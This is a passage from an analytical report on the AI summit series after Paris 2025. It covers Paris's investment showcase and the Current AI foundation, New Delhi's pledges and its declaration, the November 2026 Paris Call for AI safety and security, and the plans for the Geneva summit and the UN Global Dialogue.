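OpenAI executives also told Axios that in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting huge data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. If that is right, it is some of the best evidence that the summit was an investment showcase, because it concerns what leaders wanted in private. It needs some discounting because OpenAI was leading Stargate and had good reason to advertise demand for data centres. Heads of government would also naturally ask OpenAI about data centres,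 and may have had different conversations with Bengio.

### What the organisers could show for it

Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, made the best case for the summit. He told Computer Weekly that he had attended many government events that ended in "statements and handshakes and warm words", and that the ones that matter produce institutions and money. He therefore considered the new public-interest bodies far more important than the declaration or the missing signatures.

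**Current AI**, a non-profit foundation that supports public-interest AI, is the largest of them. The French government gave it €100 million in seed money, and its other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. By July 2026 it had commitments of more than $400 million and hoped to reach $2.5 billion over five years, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The French seed money is less than a thousandth of €109 billion, the total commitments are about a third of 1%, and the five-year target would be about 2%.

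Current AI has been slow to spend the money. It made its first grants in June 2026, 16 months after the summit, giving $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. That is less than 1% of what funders have committed. The grants pay for work such as datasets in more than 50 African languages. Current AI has also worked with the Indian government's language unit on a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages. In July it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations assembled in seven weeks.

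Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, rejects the comparison of sums, saying "Scale is not always the measure." She has a point, because a language dataset costs far less than a data centre and can still be useful to millions of people. The €109 billion was also mostly commercial money, so the gap reflects what investors wanted more than how France divided its own budget. Still, scale matters for Current AI's stated goal of a "public option" that can stand beside the big companies' models.

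The Coalition for Sustainable AI began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. France leads it with the UN Environment Programme and the ITU, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). It is an alliance for discussion and joint projects, not a fund, so it has no total to compare with the €109 billion. Müller and Spielkamp refused to take part, calling it window-dressing because its founding document contains no enforceable obligations. The lack of obligations also makes the coalition's record hard to judge. The energy observatory was a more definite promise, and the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said it would launch on 10 April 2025.

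The governance working group, which included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, worked for seven months before the summit to map what AI governance needs and who is already doing it. In their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs, report agreement on the main issues but "inconclusive" exchanges on how to make different countries' standards and policies work together, which was probably the most useful thing the group could have settled. The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, but chose not to publish it because the entries were self-reported and the rapporteurs could not check them. Members and UN officials received it for later work. The co-chairs defend agreeing on needs before designing institutions, which is sensible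 but left the summit with little to show in public.

The organisers' other achievement was the guest list. China, which was not among the Seoul signatories, signed in Paris, surprising some observers (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Its vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered to work with other countries on AI security. Seven African countries signed, up from three at Bletchley.

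The total of 58 countries makes the summit look slightly more successful than it was, however, because all 27 EU members signed individually, while only six had done so at Bletchley. Outside the EU, the number of countries rose from 22 to 31, a real gain but much less than a doubling. Some officials in European governments told CSIS that, given how little Paris had produced, they were considering asking for no more summits and working through the UN and other existing bodies instead. By then the French presidency had already announced that India would host the next summit.

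## After Paris: New Delhi, the return of safety talks and plans for Geneva

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Paris drew a little over 1,000 people, while Alanoca and Okolo (2026) give 600,000 recorded participants for New Delhi in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings Institution commentary. The state broadcaster Akashvani News (2026) reported a "footfall" of more than 500,000, which may count people more than once if they came on several days.

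Probably few of these people were delegates. For the first time in the series, the public could attend without an invitation, and a large exhibition, the India AI Impact Expo, ran beside the talks. The Indian Prime Minister's Office promised more than 600 start-ups and 13 country pavilions on over 70,000 square metres, and described the expo as a "national demonstration of AI in action". It brought in 670 million rupees (about $7 million), according to Business Today (2026), and its organisers said it was meant to let exhibitors show their products to target audiences. India put the expo at the centre of the week, whereas France had held its Business Day at a start-up campus across town from the heads of government.

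### The Indian pledges

The government's Press Information Bureau reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment over the next two years. By Friday 20 February, his count had risen to over $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion from venture capital and "deep tech" investors, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026).

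Two reports in Fortune describe the largest pledges. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) covers those made during the week, and an Associated Press story (Fortune, 2026) lists what American companies had already promised.

| Investor | Sum | Period | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its telecoms arm Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | At the summit |
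| Adani Group | $100 billion | By 2035 | At the summit |
| Amazon | $35 billion | By 2030 | Before the summit |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Four years | December 2025 |
| Google | $15 billion | Five years | October 2025 |
| Blackstone and partners | $600 million | Equity stake in the cloud start-up Neysa | At the summit |

The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion between them, over seven and almost ten years respectively. If they spend it evenly, only a little over $50 billion will arrive in the two years Vaishnaw was talking about. The three American technology companies had announced their $67.5 billion in the months before the summit. Google's new offers in New Delhi included two funds of $30 million each, tiny amounts compared with its earlier pledge. The minister's total is also hard to reconstruct. The five biggest pledges in the table come to $277.5 billion,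 so he either left out some of the older ones or rounded down a long way.

The headline investment announced at New Delhi was about twice the Paris total, but far smaller per person, at roughly $170 in India against $1,600 in France. The Indian money was also mostly domestic, whereas Macron's €109 billion depended on the Emirates and a Canadian fund. New Delhi therefore displayed investment more than it attracted it, but an investment showcase can do either, and on headline announcements New Delhi fits the description at least as well as Paris did. Vaishnaw came close to agreeing when he said that "the numbers are important" but that what mattered was the world's confidence in India's role in AI.

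### A declaration almost anyone could sign

The New Delhi declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. The official copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. All the G7 countries endorsed it, including the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. So did China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Press counts range from 88 to 91, at least partly because countries kept joining. The copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 endorsers, without Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

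The declaration has seven themes, which the organisers called "chakras": access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy-efficient systems. Under each one, governments "take note of" or "recognize" some voluntary product (the word "voluntary" appears ten times), such as a charter on spreading AI more widely, a "commons" of tools for making AI trustworthy, a network of scientific institutions or a playbook on training workers.

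The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", as Anda Bologa points out in an analysis for CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic policy. It also omits "harm" and "governance". The signatories come closest to the subject when they say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", before turning to industry-led voluntary measures and technical solutions. Counting words is a crude test, since the Paris signatories used the word "safe" without promising anything new. But the New Delhi declaration also drops the reference to the Bletchley and Seoul commitments that the Paris signatories had included.

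Bologa argues that the declaration has so many signatories because it creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech and offered other countries American technology as the base for their own systems. He could endorse the declaration without changing either position, which supports Bologa's argument.

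Britain's signature is harder to explain. In 2025 it refused to sign the Paris declaration, complaining that the text did not deal sufficiently with national security, yet a year later it endorsed one with less on the subject. This weakens the official explanation for the refusal and strengthens the suspicion that Britain was following the United States, since the two countries made the same choice both times.

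Companies made two promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve how they test models in under-represented languages and cultures. The second promise has some value for safety, because a company that tests mainly in English can easily miss a fault in Hindi or Swahili. But neither promise resembles the Seoul commitments, under which a company had to say in advance when it would stop developing a model.

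Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", and that the official outcome reflected none of this. Attendees had made a similar complaint about Paris, where the safety discussions took place at side events.

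### The trade-fair charge and India's answer

Some policymakers told Fortune that the New Delhi summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. They saw it as a natural progression from Paris, which they said had begun the shift from governance to commerce. Alanoca and Okolo agree that New Delhi continued in the French summit's direction, with less attention to governance and safety and more to innovation and promoting each country's own AI companies.

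Their more original complaint is about who got to speak. The summit admitted half a million people, but only a few hundred took part in the important conversations. Its dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, noted that civil society groups had no part in the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a distant room as the last session of the last day.

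The Indian organisers would dispute that commerce and governance are opposites. They argued that poorer countries mostly need access to AI: affordable computing power, people who know how to use it, and a say in how the technology develops. Vaishnaw told reporters that the goal of getting AI resources to everyone in society "has been accepted by all", according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). He also presented India as a trusted partner for countries that want open and affordable systems.

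Rules about dangerous models are of limited use to a government that can't get a model at all, or can lose access to one overnight. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan, so most governments depend on suppliers they have no power over. Mistral's Arthur Mensch told the summit that every hospital and public institution running AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". Bengio, whose main concern in Paris had been severe risks, also warned in New Delhi against a world split between two dominant powers.

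The case is strongest on participation. The number of non-EU countries endorsing the summit declaration rose from 31 in Paris to 63 in New Delhi. Twelve African countries signed, up from seven, although Nigeria, which had helped launch the public-interest AI platform in Paris, did not.

The access part is weaker, because the summit provided little access. Reliance and Adani plan to build in India, which does not directly help Kenya or Bolivia. One exception was Microsoft, which said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. In the declaration, governments only take note of the charter on access and attach no money or computing time to it. France had at least put seed money into Current AI. So even by India's own standard, the New Delhi summit produced less governance than Paris, and far less on dangerous models than Bletchley or Seoul.

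### Did India copy France?

Investment was the main news in New Delhi and the summit produced little on governance, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, or that Paris caused either. India had its own reasons to hold an exhibition, regardless of how Macron had promoted investment in Paris. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written during the summit, describes a government anxious about its technology services industry, whose employees do the kind of work that AI is starting to automate. India also wanted to show off models trained on Indian data and hosted on Indian computers, and to present itself as an alternative to the United States and China.

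India was also careful not to offend Washington. On the sidelines of the summit, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips. India therefore had little incentive to push for a declaration on AI risk that the Americans might refuse to sign, as they had refused to sign the milder one in Paris. This seems to explain the New Delhi declaration's lack of substance better than Reliance's money does.

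CEPA doesn't treat Paris as the sole turning point either. Bologa describes a gradual shift that began in Seoul, where governments started to discuss how countries use AI across their economies, and was completed in New Delhi.

India probably did take the format from Paris. Earlier hosts had kept their large investment announcements separate from their summits. Macron showed that a host could announce a national investment total during the summit and dominate the news with it, and India, as co-chair, saw him do it. Paris had a real but limited influence by making the investment showcase an acceptable kind of AI summit.

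Chatham House argues that a summit with so many participants and agendas will not settle difficult questions. It says governments, scientists and companies should work out solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings, on projects such as technical standards and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, then use the big summits to spread them. Chatham House admits that many agreements are worth little without the United States and China, and a smaller meeting does not make either country more willing to agree. Macron tried a smaller meeting nine months later.

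### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron hosted about 50 government leaders, company heads and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video to discuss the security risks of frontier AI. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined. Macron said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The meeting was not part of the summit series, and the text it produced, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is unrelated to the Paris declaration of 2025.

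The full text, published in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments:

1. **Evaluation.** The signatories will establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It is to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on growing autonomy and loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.
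2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.
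3. **Warning.** Governments, researchers and companies will share information about serious incidents, such as cyberattacks and failures to control an AI system. Governments will also offer whistleblowers secure channels to report dangers without retaliation.

This is a major change for France. In 2025 Macron's special envoy kept loss of control off the agenda because she saw no evidence of the risk. Twenty-one months later he signed a text that lists it among the main dangers. Some critics of the 2025 summit also returned. Bengio's organisation LawZero and the French group SaferAI, founded by Siméon Campos, are among the civil society signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

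The Canadian list has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The text stayed open, and the Dutch government's list from the following day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Japan's Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

The absences matter more, because a warning system that leaves out the two leading AI powers and one of the top three model developers will miss a lot of incidents. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Only five of the sixteen companies behind the Seoul commitments are on either list. India, which hosted the last summit, and Switzerland, which will host the next, are missing from both.

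CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, objected that the Paris Call is too weak. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for firm international limits on AI, so he was likely to want more. But the text supports the criticism, since it sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. Developers promise to be able to shut a model down, without agreeing on what should make them do so. The Paris Call, issued in November 2026, still lacks the severe-risk thresholds that were due in Paris in February 2025. It is weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, but broader on incident reporting, liability and whistleblowers.

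### What brought safety back

In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French version of the record, the signatories cite several steps that led to the Paris Call, including the Seoul commitments, the AI meeting at the G7 in Evian, a UN Security Council session on 23 September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The last is probably the appeal of 21 September in which leaders from more than twenty countries asked for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France had not signed that appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but seven weeks later it cited the call as groundwork for the Paris Call.

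Companies had changed their tone as well. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) reported that in September the heads of leading AI firms called for a slowdown because they feared losing control of the technology. In Paris in 2025, Google's chief executive had said the biggest risk could be missing out. The industry's call for caution made it much easier for a president courting it to hold a safety meeting.

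France was still promoting its AI industry, but it had moved the promotion to a separate event. On 2 December, 23 days after the Paris Call, Macron attended a summit of "Tech Creators", and his office announced a public-private initiative for European research on "sovereign" AI in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It also published a second "Paris call" that day, for European technological leadership and competitiveness. The timing looks a lot like Britain's after Bletchley.

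This counts against the idea that Paris permanently replaced safety with investment. The same president pursued both within a month, so one does not rule out the other. But the summit series has not yet returned its focus to safety. Safety talks resumed at the G7, the Security Council and a one-day meeting at the Élysée, outside the forum Britain created for them.

### Geneva and the United Nations

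Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026), the Swiss government set out its broad plans on 12 August 2026, before the September appeals and the Paris Call. The Geneva summit may be a different kind of event, because Switzerland has no national AI champion on the scale of Mistral or Reliance to promote, and Chatham House names it among the states that are good at building consensus.

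Alanoca and Okolo want the Swiss to involve civil society in designing the agenda, choose dates that suit people from different regions, and help participants with visas and costs in one of the world's most expensive cities. They are wary of Geneva's record because almost half the speakers at the ITU's 2025 AI for Good summit there came from technology companies. Bologa expects the countries that can offer computing power, training and finance to keep shaping the agenda. The United Arab Emirates, the planned partner for 2028, was the largest investor in the €109 billion package Macron announced.

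In August 2025 the UN General Assembly gave governments another place to discuss AI governance. Resolution 79/325 created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel of 40 experts to inform it. The resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit, and the second for New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, which addresses Anne Bouverot's complaint that most countries had no say more fully than any summit guest list does.

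Like the summits, the UN process cannot bind anyone and faces US hostility to central oversight. Chatham House puts more hope in scientists, who can build trust between rival governments by establishing facts that both accept. That approach also has limits, since Washington declined to back the 2026 edition of Bengio's safety report. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The Swiss will have to persuade governments that Geneva is still the place to negotiate, when they can also take AI to New York or the G20 that year.
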